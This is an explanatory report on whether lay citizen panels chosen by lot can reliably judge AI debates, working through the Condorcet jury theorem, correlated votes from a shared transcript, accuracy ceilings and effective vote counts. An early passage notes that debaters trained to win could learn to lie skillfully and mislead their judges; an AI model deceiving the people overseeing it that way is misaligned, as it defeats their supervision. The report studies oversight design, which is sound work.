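# The Condorcet jury theorem and lay panels that judge AI debates

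## The jury theorem and AI debate

The Condorcet jury theorem is about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chances improve as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the idea in 1785, and political philosophers have since used it to argue that large democratic bodies tend to decide well.

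In AI debate, a much newer idea, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI model decides which is right. This is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Experiments have mostly used a single judge for each debate. A lay panel would replace that judge with a group of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Each juror would read the transcript (the full text of the debate) and vote, and the majority would decide. Condorcet's theorem supports using such a panel only if its conditions hold.

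### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the side that said the most useful true thing. The debate is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. In the original version the two systems may give the same answer, but experimenters usually assign them opposite sides.

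The proposal gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first system replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second points out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge knew nothing about passport services and has heard only a small part of what could be said about either place. But a strong debater with a better argument would have used it, so a single exchange between strong opponents is also evidence about the arguments they did not make. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

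The case for AI debate depends on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Honesty would then be the winning strategy, and training AIs to win would also train them to be honest. If the assumption is false, the same training teaches them to lie skillfully.

Irving and colleagues regarded the assumption as an empirical question and had little evidence for it. In their one formal experiment, two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, it chose the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time. Their only evidence on human judges came from informal games about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and they conceded that one might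 accept debate for cats and dogs but still doubt it for complex moral questions.

Later experiments gave mixed results, and the assumption now looks more plausible for human judges than for AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed lay participants debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific developments that few people follow, such as lab-grown embryo models. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When weaker AI models were the judges, debate helped a few, made little difference to most and made some worse. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, so the experiment does not show how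 well people would judge debates between systems trained to persuade.

### Why a panel, and why by lot

One reason to add judges is that a single judge has blind spots. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. The first remedy they list is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. The idea is still on the research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether pooling the responses of several human raters improves the supervision of AI models.

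The other reason concerns values. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists questions that two systems might debate, from the solution of a set of equations to which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. The choice of judge hardly matters for the equations, provided the judge can follow the algebra, but it matters a great deal for the immigration policies, where one judge's convictions could settle the outcome. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) assumes that people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. The paper nonetheless considers only one individual's values, on the ground that this case is hard enough.

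Others have asked who should supply the values. Companies commonly tune their models on the preferences of human raters, but Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, object that these raters are usually convenience samples that over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. They propose either selecting raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to fill citizens' assemblies, or keeping all the raters and reweighting them. DemocracyNext's *ai governance* makes a similar argument about AI policy in general, saying that everyday people, chosen by lot and given time to deliberate, should determine how the technology reflects human values, rather than a narrow elite. Neither source discusses AI debate, but anyone who accepts that debates on contested questions need a judge, and that no one person has the standing to be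 that judge, is likely to favour a lay panel.

The argument that a lay panel is accurate is separate from the argument that it is representative, and the jury theorem bears only on accuracy. A panel might mirror the population perfectly and still get the answer wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem measures a group's decision against an external standard of correctness and does not address participation rights or legitimacy. This is somewhat awkward for the lay panel, since the case for representation is strongest on exactly those questions where people doubt that a correct answer exists.

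### The theorem

Later authors gave Condorcet's result an exact mathematical form. A group of n people chooses between two options by majority vote, with n odd so that no tie can occur. Exactly one option is correct, and what makes it correct (the correctness standard) does not depend on the vote. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, called the voter's competence, and p is greater than one half. The votes are independent, which means that knowing whether one voter is right does not help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as n grows, approaching 1.

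The probability itself is a sum:

M(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), taken over every whole number k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of voters who are right. C(n, k) counts the ways of picking which k of the n voters those are, and the remaining factors give the probability of any one such pattern. Take three jurors with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain over a juror alone. Larger panels gain more:

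| Jurors | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The law of large numbers explains why the figures in the first column climb towards 1. Each vote is like the toss of a coin biased towards the correct answer, and over many tosses the share of correct votes settles near p. Its typical distance from p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of jurors. With p = 0.6 and eleven jurors, this is about 0.15, so the share of correct votes quite often drops below one half. With 101 jurors it is about 0.05, so a wrong majority requires a deviation about twice the typical size.

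That argument covers the limit. To see why each step upwards helps, add two jurors to an odd panel. They can change the result only if the panel stood one vote apart. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Write the old panel size as 2m + 1. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the majority's accuracy:

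C(2m + 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly the last, which is positive when p is above one half, zero when p equals one half, and negative when p is below one half. For the step from one juror to three at p = 0.6, the expression equals 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is the gain in the table.

When each juror is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and every added pair of jurors makes the majority less accurate. At p = 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, a majority of eleven about 25%, and a panel of 101 is almost certain to pick the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who notices it can do better by reversing every judgement. But the voter has to notice it first, which is hard in the debates where people most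 want a panel, because nobody can readily check the answers. Irving and Askell suspected that debate itself has a similar threshold, amplifying the reasoning of a strong judge and the biases of a weak one. A majority vote would then push accuracy further in the same direction.

Majority accuracy rises slowly with panel size when jurors are barely better than chance. If each juror is right with probability 0.51, a panel of 101 is right only 58% of the time, and even 1,001 jurors would reach no more than about 74%. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the convergence to certainty as fast even for slightly competent voters, which is fair at 0.6 but not at 0.51. Raising each juror's competence by a few percentage points improves accuracy more than adding several hundred jurors.

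Experiments with human votes on AI debates are still too small to test the formula. Carro and colleagues grouped their participants' answers and found that majority votes went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and confidence-weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the largest gains of any multi-judge procedure they tried. Most of the improvement came from the debate and little from the voting, because individuals in the pool they drew the groups from were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate. By the formula, a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy should be right 66.7% of the time. The simple majorities scored lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

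### More reliable, or infallible?

Condorcet's theorem concludes that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and that huge groups are practically infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first conclusion but reject the second, which they think has for decades led some readers to trust crowds too much and others to dismiss jury theorems altogether. They object that voters share evidence, as jurors share a transcript, and that when this evidence is misleading, additional voters are likely to be misled too. Using weaker premises that allow for this, they show that reliability still increases with group size but levels off short of certainty.

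Even the more modest conclusion, that reliability grows with the size of the panel, needs the premise of equal competence. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. A majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the strong voter would do better alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the growth in reliability returns if the organisers draw each panel afresh and at random from a large pool of people who all beat chance. In a large pool made up of these two types in the same proportions, a person picked at random is right 70% of the time, and a majority of three picked at random is right 78.4% of the time. The lottery gives every seat on the panel the same expected competence, even though citizens still differ in ability. This is an argument for sortition on grounds of accuracy, separate from fairness.

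The argument is also narrower than it may seem, because it applies only to comparisons of a large lay panel with a small one or with one citizen picked at random. Jurors who are each right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) would need about forty independent votes to match an expert who is right 90% of the time.

A lottery can therefore replace the condition of equal competence, and the organisers can ensure that the question has two possible answers and the panel has an odd number of seats. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. The votes may not be independent, because every juror has read the same transcript. Jurors may not beat chance, because the debaters know more than they do and have been rewarded in training for winning. And some questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better, may have no correct answer.

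## Why jurors who watch the same debate do not vote independently

Because all the jurors on a lay panel read the same debate, their votes are not independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. This is true even if the organisers keep jurors from influencing one another by having each read the transcript alone, forbidding discussion and holding a secret ballot.

### Secret ballots and common causes

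Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are probabilistically independent, meaning that whether one juror is right does not help predict whether another is. A secret ballot guarantees only causal independence, meaning that no juror's vote affects another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence as a tempting mistake. People who have never met can still make the same error if the same thing misled them all.

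Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, in late 2007, whether a recession is coming. The advisers are not allowed to communicate, and the government adopts the majority view. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most sensible advisers will wrongly predict growth. The same will happen if they all interpret the figures with the same faulty assumptions. Even bad weather could affect the vote, by giving several advisers a headache on the day they make their forecasts. The votes are therefore not probabilistically independent, because someone who knew that a recession was coming, and saw the first few advisers deny it, would suspect that something was misleading them and would expect the others to deny it too.

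In an AI debate, the transcript is by design a common cause of the jurors' votes, since the debaters can affect the votes only through what they say. Other common causes include the wording of the question, the instructions to jurors and any widespread public misconception. The resulting correlation between votes is usually positive. If one juror votes correctly, the transcript was probably helpful, so the next juror is more likely to vote correctly too.

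Most modern versions of Condorcet's theorem assume that votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. This would be reasonable if the correct answer were the only thing that influenced more than one vote, but jurors who watch the same debate also share its evidence. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) applies a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1956) to group judgements. If several things are correlated and none of them affects another, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once those causes are held fixed. The votes of a lay panel can therefore be independent given the question and the transcript, but not given the question alone.

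Contact between jurors may be a smaller problem than a misleading transcript that they all read. A handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann describes a model in which each juror copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own judgement, which is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the panel grows, provided that the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 60%, the probability of copying can be anything below one in six, because even when the leader is wrong, the other jurors still vote correctly more than half the time. Adding jurors does not correct for a transcript that misleads most of its readers, because the new jurors read it too.

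### When all jurors have the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, examine what happens to the theorem when every juror relies on the same body of evidence. If jurors each viewed a crime scene from a different angle, every new juror would add new evidence, and Condorcet's conclusion could hold. The same would be true if each member of a lay panel watched a separate debate. In a courtroom, all the jurors review the same evidence, and the law forbids them to use anything they have learned elsewhere, so a new juror adds only another interpretation of that evidence.

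In the courtroom model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. To define competence, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. Jurors are competent if, whatever the evidence, each is more likely than not to agree with this observer. The evidence is misleading if it would lead even the ideal observer to the wrong answer. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene.

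The simplest version of the model needs only two probabilities. Let s be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and c the probability that a juror agrees with the ideal observer. Condorcet's formula, with c in place of p, gives the probability M that a majority of the jurors agrees with the ideal observer. The majority is then correct with probability

s · M + (1 − s) · (1 − M).

The first term covers cases where the evidence is not misleading and the majority interprets it correctly. The second covers cases where the evidence is misleading and the majority misinterprets it, so the two errors cancel out. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the expression approaches s. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling, which Dietrich and List identify as the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

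Adding jurors corrects errors in interpreting the evidence, but not flaws in the evidence itself. More competent jurors do not raise the ceiling on the jury's accuracy in this model either. They only let a smaller jury come close to it, and they are more likely than less competent jurors to be wrong when the evidence is misleading. Earlier work on correlated votes had mostly found that dependence slows the approach to certainty, so a larger jury could make up for it, but no jury is large enough to reach certainty when its members share the same evidence.

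Shared evidence also limits how much anyone can learn from a verdict. In Condorcet's model, a unanimous vote by a large jury is almost conclusive. When jurors share evidence, a unanimous vote shows only which way that evidence points, so an outsider has no reason to be more confident than the ideal observer. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time in either case, and a court requires 95% certainty to convict. Dietrich and List remark that in such cases a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

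### What drawing lots does

Dietrich and List assume that the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. A simple argument supports this assumption if the organisers choose jurors by lot. Suppose every citizen read the same transcript and voted on the same question, and a share q of them chose the correct answer. A citizen picked at random would then be right with probability q. Picking one citizen hardly changes the probability for the next. In a population of a million with q = 0.7, removing one person who would vote correctly lowers the share among the rest to 0.6999997. For practical purposes, each juror is therefore an independent draw with the same probability of voting correctly.

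This argument does not depend on how people reason. Citizens may have read the same newspapers, belong to political camps whose members nearly all react alike, or know things about the subject that neither debater mentioned. All of this affects q, but once q is fixed, one randomly chosen citizen's vote gives no further information about another's.

The panel works like an opinion poll on how the public would respond to one debate. With 101 jurors, the share of correct votes typically differs from q by about five percentage points, so the panel will nearly always side with the public unless the public is closely divided. As the panel grows, its verdict approaches that of a referendum in which every citizen has read the transcript. Adding jurors does not show how the public would have responded to a different debate on the same question, in which one side opened with a better argument or noticed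 a mistake it had missed in this one.

Votes are exchangeable if swapping any two jurors leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is true when jurors are chosen by lottery. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable votes behaves like independent draws that share one randomly chosen probability of being correct. Krishna Ladha used this result in 1993 to prove a jury theorem for correlated votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that the shared probability can represent a common source of information or a common element in how people process evidence. For a lay panel, the shared probability is q, which is random because we don't know which transcript the debaters will produce.

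If the jurors meet in the same hot room, or vote on the day of an alarming news story, the transcript is no longer the only common influence on their votes. The analysis then has to hold these conditions fixed along with the transcript, and q becomes the share of citizens who would vote correctly given both.

Refusals cause a different problem, because the panel then samples only people willing to serve. Suppose that one citizen in ten is willing, and that a transcript would persuade 60% of the willing but only 45% of the rest to choose the correct answer. A large panel would get the question right, but a referendum would get it wrong, with 46.5% voting correctly. Refusals could equally make the panel less accurate than the public. They do not make the votes dependent, provided that the organisers draw at random from those who accept, but q then describes volunteers rather than the public.

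Organisers often stratify the lottery as well, reserving seats so that the panel matches the population in age, education or other traits. Seats reserved for different groups may then have different probabilities of a correct vote. If the quotas are proportional and the draw within each group is random, the average over all seats is still q, and the votes are still independent given the transcript. Stratifying also makes the poll a little more precise. If a transcript would persuade 90% of one half of the population and 50% of the other, reserving half the seats for each group reduces the typical sampling error by about 10%. Quotas reduce the bias from refusals too, but only where the traits they cover explain why some people accept and others decline.

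### Independence or competence

A lottery thus makes the votes independent once the transcript is fixed, but Condorcet's theorem then depends on q instead of the average p. A large panel is therefore almost certain to be right whatever the debaters say only if most citizens would vote correctly after every possible transcript.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, finds that nearly every use of the theorem fails to justify competence and independence together, because the argument for each premise concerns a different kind of case. His example is judges in criminal cases. They are sometimes fooled, but over many cases they are right more often than wrong, so they are competent on a case picked at random. The argument for independence instead concerns one particular case. Given the witnesses and the discussion in that case, nothing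 remains that could connect one judge's vote to another's.

The later handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann sets out the options in a table, which in simplified form looks like this:

| What is held fixed | Are the votes independent? | Are voters better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

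"Implausible" in the last row means that voters cannot be expected to do better than chance in every case, not that they usually do worse. In the chapter's example, a defendant is innocent but looks exactly like the murderer in the security footage. Most jurors will convict, and a juror who was not paying attention is more likely to be right.

Dietrich thinks that organisers usually cannot check whether a given transcript is one of the good ones without already knowing the answer. Someone who reads a transcript in which the case for answer A is overwhelming can predict that most jurors will vote for A, so q is close to 1 if A is correct and close to 0 if A is wrong. To tell which, the organisers would have to know whether A is correct, and then they would not need a panel. This is a serious obstacle for AI debate, which is meant for questions that the organisers cannot answer themselves.

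In a single debate, nobody knows whether jurors beat chance. Averaged over many debates, jurors may well beat chance, but their votes are known not to be independent, so Dietrich's verdict is in one respect harsher. Condorcet's conclusion about very large panels therefore has no secure basis in either case.

### A theorem with a ceiling

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the problem by assuming less competence. They still assume that votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, but they allow q to fall below one half some of the time. They require only that q "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that for every ε > 0, q is at least as likely to equal 1/2 + ε as 1/2 − ε. For example, transcripts that would persuade 60% of citizens of the truth must be at least as common as those that would persuade 40%, and transcripts that would persuade 90% must be at least as common as those that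 would persuade 10%.

Under these two premises, the accuracy of the majority, averaged over all transcripts, never falls as the panel grows. Except in degenerate cases it rises. It approaches

P(q > 1/2) + ½ · P(q = 1/2).

This is the ceiling on a lay panel's accuracy. A large enough panel is almost certain to be right on any transcript with q above one half, and almost certain to be wrong on any with q below it. If q is exactly one half, a panel of any size is no better than a coin toss, which accounts for the second term. *Odds Law* (2026) restates the result in terms of error. In the limit, the majority is wrong exactly as often as shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the approach to certainty.

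The earlier formula for the effect of adding two jurors explains why accuracy rises. With q in place of p, it contains the factors [q(1 − q)]^(m + 1) and (2q − 1), so replacing q with 1 − q changes the sign of the effect but not its size. Adding two jurors therefore raises accuracy on a transcript with q = 0.6 exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on one with q = 0.4. If the transcript with the higher q in each such pair is at least as common as the other, the gains are at least as large as the losses.

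High average competence does not guarantee that a larger group will be more accurate, as an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann shows. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter right 49% of the time. A single voter is right 74% of the time, a majority of 101 about 71%, and a majority of 1,001 about 63%, with accuracy falling towards 50% as the group grows further. Adding voters barely helps on the easy problems, where one voter is already nearly always right, but on the misleading ones it eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

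A large panel can do worse than a single juror even when most transcripts are good. If each juror's chance q of judging correctly were 0.95 on 60% of transcripts and 0.45 on the other 40%, one juror would be right 75% of the time and a very large panel only 60%. This mixture violates the premise that q tends to exceed one half, because there are no transcripts at 0.55 to balance those at 0.45. A lay panel could plausibly face a similar mixture, with many debates that almost everyone judges correctly and a substantial minority that slightly more than half the public judges incorrectly.

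The ceiling on a lay panel's accuracy also differs from Dietrich and List's. They count evidence as misleading only when it would fool an ideal observer, and they assume that ordinary jurors tend to vote as that observer would. This report calls a transcript misleading if most citizens would vote for the wrong answer after reading it, even if a careful specialist would not be fooled. An honest debater might state the decisive argument in full and still lose because most people did not follow it. The ceiling for a panel of citizens could then be well below an ideal reader's, given the same transcripts.

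### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of transcripts have q = 0.7 and the remaining 20% have q = 0.3. A randomly chosen juror is right with probability

p = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If the votes were independent, Condorcet's formula would apply with p = 0.62, and a majority of eleven would be right 79.6% of the time. Because the jurors share a transcript, one has to apply the formula to each kind of transcript separately and then take the average. On the good transcripts, eleven jurors reach the right verdict with probability 0.922. On the misleading ones they do so with probability 0.078. The panel's overall accuracy is therefore

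0.8 × 0.922 + 0.2 × 0.078 = 0.753.

The same calculation for other panel sizes gives these figures:

| Jurors | If votes were independent | With a shared transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.796 | 0.753 |
| 31 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| 101 | 0.993 | 0.800 |

Sharing a transcript barely affects the accuracy of a three-juror panel, but a panel of 101 that would almost always be right if its jurors voted independently is instead wrong in one debate out of five. Accuracy has a ceiling of 0.8, the share of transcripts with q above one half, and a panel of 31 has practically reached it. Adding more jurors makes the panel slightly more reliable on the good transcripts, where it is already right 99% of the time. On the misleading ones, larger panels do worse. A single juror is right in 30% of cases, a panel of eleven in about 8%, and a panel of 101 almost never.

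The same example shows how the jurors' votes depend on each other. Before any vote, a given juror has a 62% chance of being right. That chance rises to 66% if another juror was right and drops to 55% if the other was wrong. These shifts accumulate over many votes. Dietrich and List imagine an observer who knows the truth and learns that the first ten jurors all voted wrongly. If the jurors were independent, the eleventh would still have a 38% chance of being wrong. In the example the chance is 70%, because after ten errors in a row the transcript is almost certainly misleading.

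In this example, the size of the majority gives little evidence to an outsider who does not know the correct answer, because good and misleading transcripts produce equally lopsided votes. Suppose that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the same figures apply whichever is correct. If eleven independent jurors voted unanimously for one answer, it would be correct with probability 0.995. With a shared transcript, the probability is 0.80, and adding jurors to the unanimous panel would not raise it. If misleading transcripts usually produced close votes, a large majority would be better evidence.

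The example is an instance of a simpler theorem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* about two kinds of problem. Voters are right on easy problems with some probability above one half, and wrong on hard problems with that same probability. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy problems, rising if most problems are easy and falling if most are hard. If the proportions in the example were reversed, so that 80% of transcripts were misleading, one juror would be right 38% of the time and a large panel only 20%.

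### Is the ceiling an objection?

A defender of lay panels can accept all of this and reply that the ceiling does not refute the case for using them. No procedure that relies on one transcript can be expected to do better than that transcript allows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a group which performs as well as its evidence should count as a success. In the worked example, increasing the panel from one juror to eleven raises accuracy from 62% to 75%, and increasing it to 101 raises accuracy to 80%. This is far from infallible, but it is a large gain over a single judge chosen from the same public. Whenever q tends to exceed one half, the ceiling is at least as high as p, so a larger panel does not do worse on average than one juror.

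The reply is sound if that premise holds, but nobody has established it for AI debates. The reply also changes what the organisers should try to improve. Under Condorcet's theorem, they could make up for weak jurors by adding more of them. With a shared transcript, they can raise the limit on the panel's accuracy only by bringing some transcripts from below one half to above it. Changing a transcript that would persuade 45% of citizens into one that would persuade 55% changes a large panel's verdict from wrong to right. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 on a transcript that already persuades most people would make a single juror much more accurate but hardly affects a large panel.

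Discussion gives jurors another common cause, and critics have worried that it destroys independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that one can hold the discussion fixed along with the rest of the evidence, and that its value then depends on whether it makes hard problems easier. A discussion that brings out an argument most jurors had missed may turn a wrong majority into a right one. However, a panel that talks is no longer a simple poll of the public's response to the transcript, since another panel with the same transcript might have had a different discussion.

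The average accuracy of individual judges is not enough to determine the ceiling for real debates. Carro and colleagues found that lay participants were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate. If every transcript had q = 0.576, the ceiling would be 1. If everyone judged 57.6% of the transcripts correctly and the rest incorrectly, the ceiling would be 0.576, and a panel would be no better than one juror. If slightly under half the public judged most transcripts correctly and everyone judged the rest correctly, the ceiling could be as low as about 0.15. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to have many people judge each transcript and to report the results for each one separately.

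## How many independent votes a panel is worth

Jurors who read the same transcript cast correlated votes, and the strength of the correlation determines how much each extra juror adds. That strength depends on how much q, the share of citizens who would vote correctly, varies from one transcript to the next.

### Correlation and effective votes

Given a particular transcript, two jurors are both right with probability q². Over all transcripts, then, they are both right with a probability equal to the average of q². Two independent jurors would both be right with probability p². The difference between these two numbers is the variance of q, and dividing it by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), gives the pairwise correlation:

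ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation is 0 if q is the same for every transcript. It is 1 if each transcript leads either everyone or no one to the correct answer. It cannot be negative if the organisers draw jurors by a simple lottery from a large public, because a variance cannot be negative.

In the earlier example, 80% of transcripts had q = 0.7 and the rest had q = 0.3, so p was 0.62. The variance of q is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256, and ρ is 0.0256/0.2356, or about 0.11. Even a correlation this small matters in a large panel because it affects every pair of jurors, and a panel of 101 contains 5,050 pairs.

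The share of correct votes on a panel of n jurors has variance

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for n independent jurors, and the second shows how much the correlation inflates it. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians use the same formula, from Leslie Kish (1965), when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers are not independent. In the example, three jurors are worth 2.5 independent votes, eleven are worth 5.3, and 101 are worth 8.5. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so no panel in the example is worth more than about nine independent votes.

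### The same correlation with different accuracy

The effective number of votes measures how much the panel's vote share varies, not how often its majority is right. Nine independent jurors with p = 0.62 would reach the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 80% for the panel of 101 in the example. The gap can be much larger, as the three mixtures of transcripts in the table below show. Each has p = 0.62 and ρ = 0.11, so 101 jurors are worth 8.5 votes in all three.

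| Mixture of transcripts | Accuracy of 101 jurors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with q = 0.70, 20% with q = 0.30 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% with q = 0.94, 80% with q = 0.54 | 83% | 100% |
| 50% with q = 0.78, 50% with q = 0.46 | 60% | 50% |

In the second mixture, a majority of the public judges every transcript correctly, though on most transcripts the majority is slight, so a big enough panel is nearly always right. In the third, half the transcripts mislead a slight majority of the public, and a panel of 101 is right slightly less often than one juror. Someone who knew only p and ρ could not tell these cases apart. A high correlation means that adding jurors will soon stop reducing the variation in the vote share, but to find the limit on a large panel's accuracy, organisers also need to know how often q falls below one half.

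The correlation depends as much on the set of transcripts as on the jurors. If researchers add some very easy debates and some very confusing ones to their sample, q varies more and ρ usually rises, even if the jurors stay the same.

### What a lopsided vote proves

Suppose that a panel of 101 votes 71 to 30 for answer A. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and jurors are equally competent whichever is correct, the evidential value of independent votes is easy to calculate. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same number. Votes on opposite sides cancel out in pairs, and a majority with a margin of d votes is right with odds of

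[p/(1 − p)]^d to 1.

Here d is 41. With p = 0.62, the odds are about 520 million to one.

As List notes in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, if jurors vote independently, how conclusive their verdict is depends only on their competence and the absolute margin, not on the size of the jury or the proportion of votes. A vote of 521 to 480 would therefore be as conclusive as 71 to 30 or a unanimous vote by 41 jurors. Few people would trust a 52% majority as much as a unanimous vote, and they would be right not to when the jurors share a transcript, because their votes are then not independent.

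With the shared transcript of the 80/20 example, the odds that the majority is right are instead

(0.8r^d + 0.2) / (0.2r^d + 0.8), with r = 0.7/0.3.

As the margin grows, r^d dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and the odds approach 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1.

| Margin in votes | Odds if votes were independent | Odds with a shared transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 4.3 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
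| 5 | 12 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 11 | 218 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 41 | 520 million to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

A margin of five votes already reveals which way the transcript points, and further votes add almost nothing.

A large majority is better evidence when misleading transcripts produce close votes. In the third mixture in the earlier table, 54% of the readers of a misleading transcript choose the wrong answer, and the odds that a 71-to-30 majority is right are about 54 to 1. A 55-to-46 majority is probably wrong, with odds of about 4 to 1 against it, because a transcript with q = 0.78 would almost never split the panel so evenly. A unanimous panel of nine has the same margin of nine votes, but the odds that it is right are about 28 to 1. When votes share a cause, the proportion matters as well as the margin, and nobody can interpret either without knowing how q is distributed.

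### Models of correlated votes

Models of dependence between voters differ in what they assume about its source. In the best-known model, introduced by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, jurors sometimes copy an opinion leader. In their version, the leader is exactly as competent as the jurors. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two jurors' votes is then the square of the probability that a juror copies, because the leader links their votes only when both copy.

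To match the correlation of 0.11 in the 80/20 example, each juror would have to copy the leader about a third of the time. A juror would then be right with probability 0.75 when the leader is right and 0.42 when the leader is wrong. A very large panel would side with the leader every time and so be right 62% of the time, no more often than one juror. A growing panel would approach certainty of being right only if jurors copied the leader less than 19% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.04.

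A transcript is like an opinion leader because it can push everyone in the same direction. Later versions of the model fit better because they allow the leader's competence to differ from the jurors'. The 80/20 example results if the leader is right 80% of the time and each juror copies the leader with probability 0.4 and otherwise tosses a coin. But the leader can only be right or wrong, so q has just two possible values. Debates can vary more than that, since some are nearly balanced and others persuade 60% or 90% of their readers.

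Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem does not assume any particular source of dependence. It needs only the jurors' average competence and the correlations between pairs. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, state the result as a guarantee. For jurors with average competence above one half, the probability that the majority is right is at least

d² / (σ² + d²).

In this formula, d is the number of correct votes the panel can expect beyond half its members, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Negative correlations reduce σ² and so raise the guarantee. In an extreme case from Arrhenius and Markström, exactly a bare majority of jurors, chosen at random, is right every time, so the panel is never wrong even though each juror is right only slightly more than half the time. With 101 jurors and the correlation from the example, the guaranteed accuracy is only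 34%, while the panel's actual accuracy is 80%. Adding jurors can never raise the guarantee above 36%. The guarantee is weak because it must hold for every pattern of votes with those averages.

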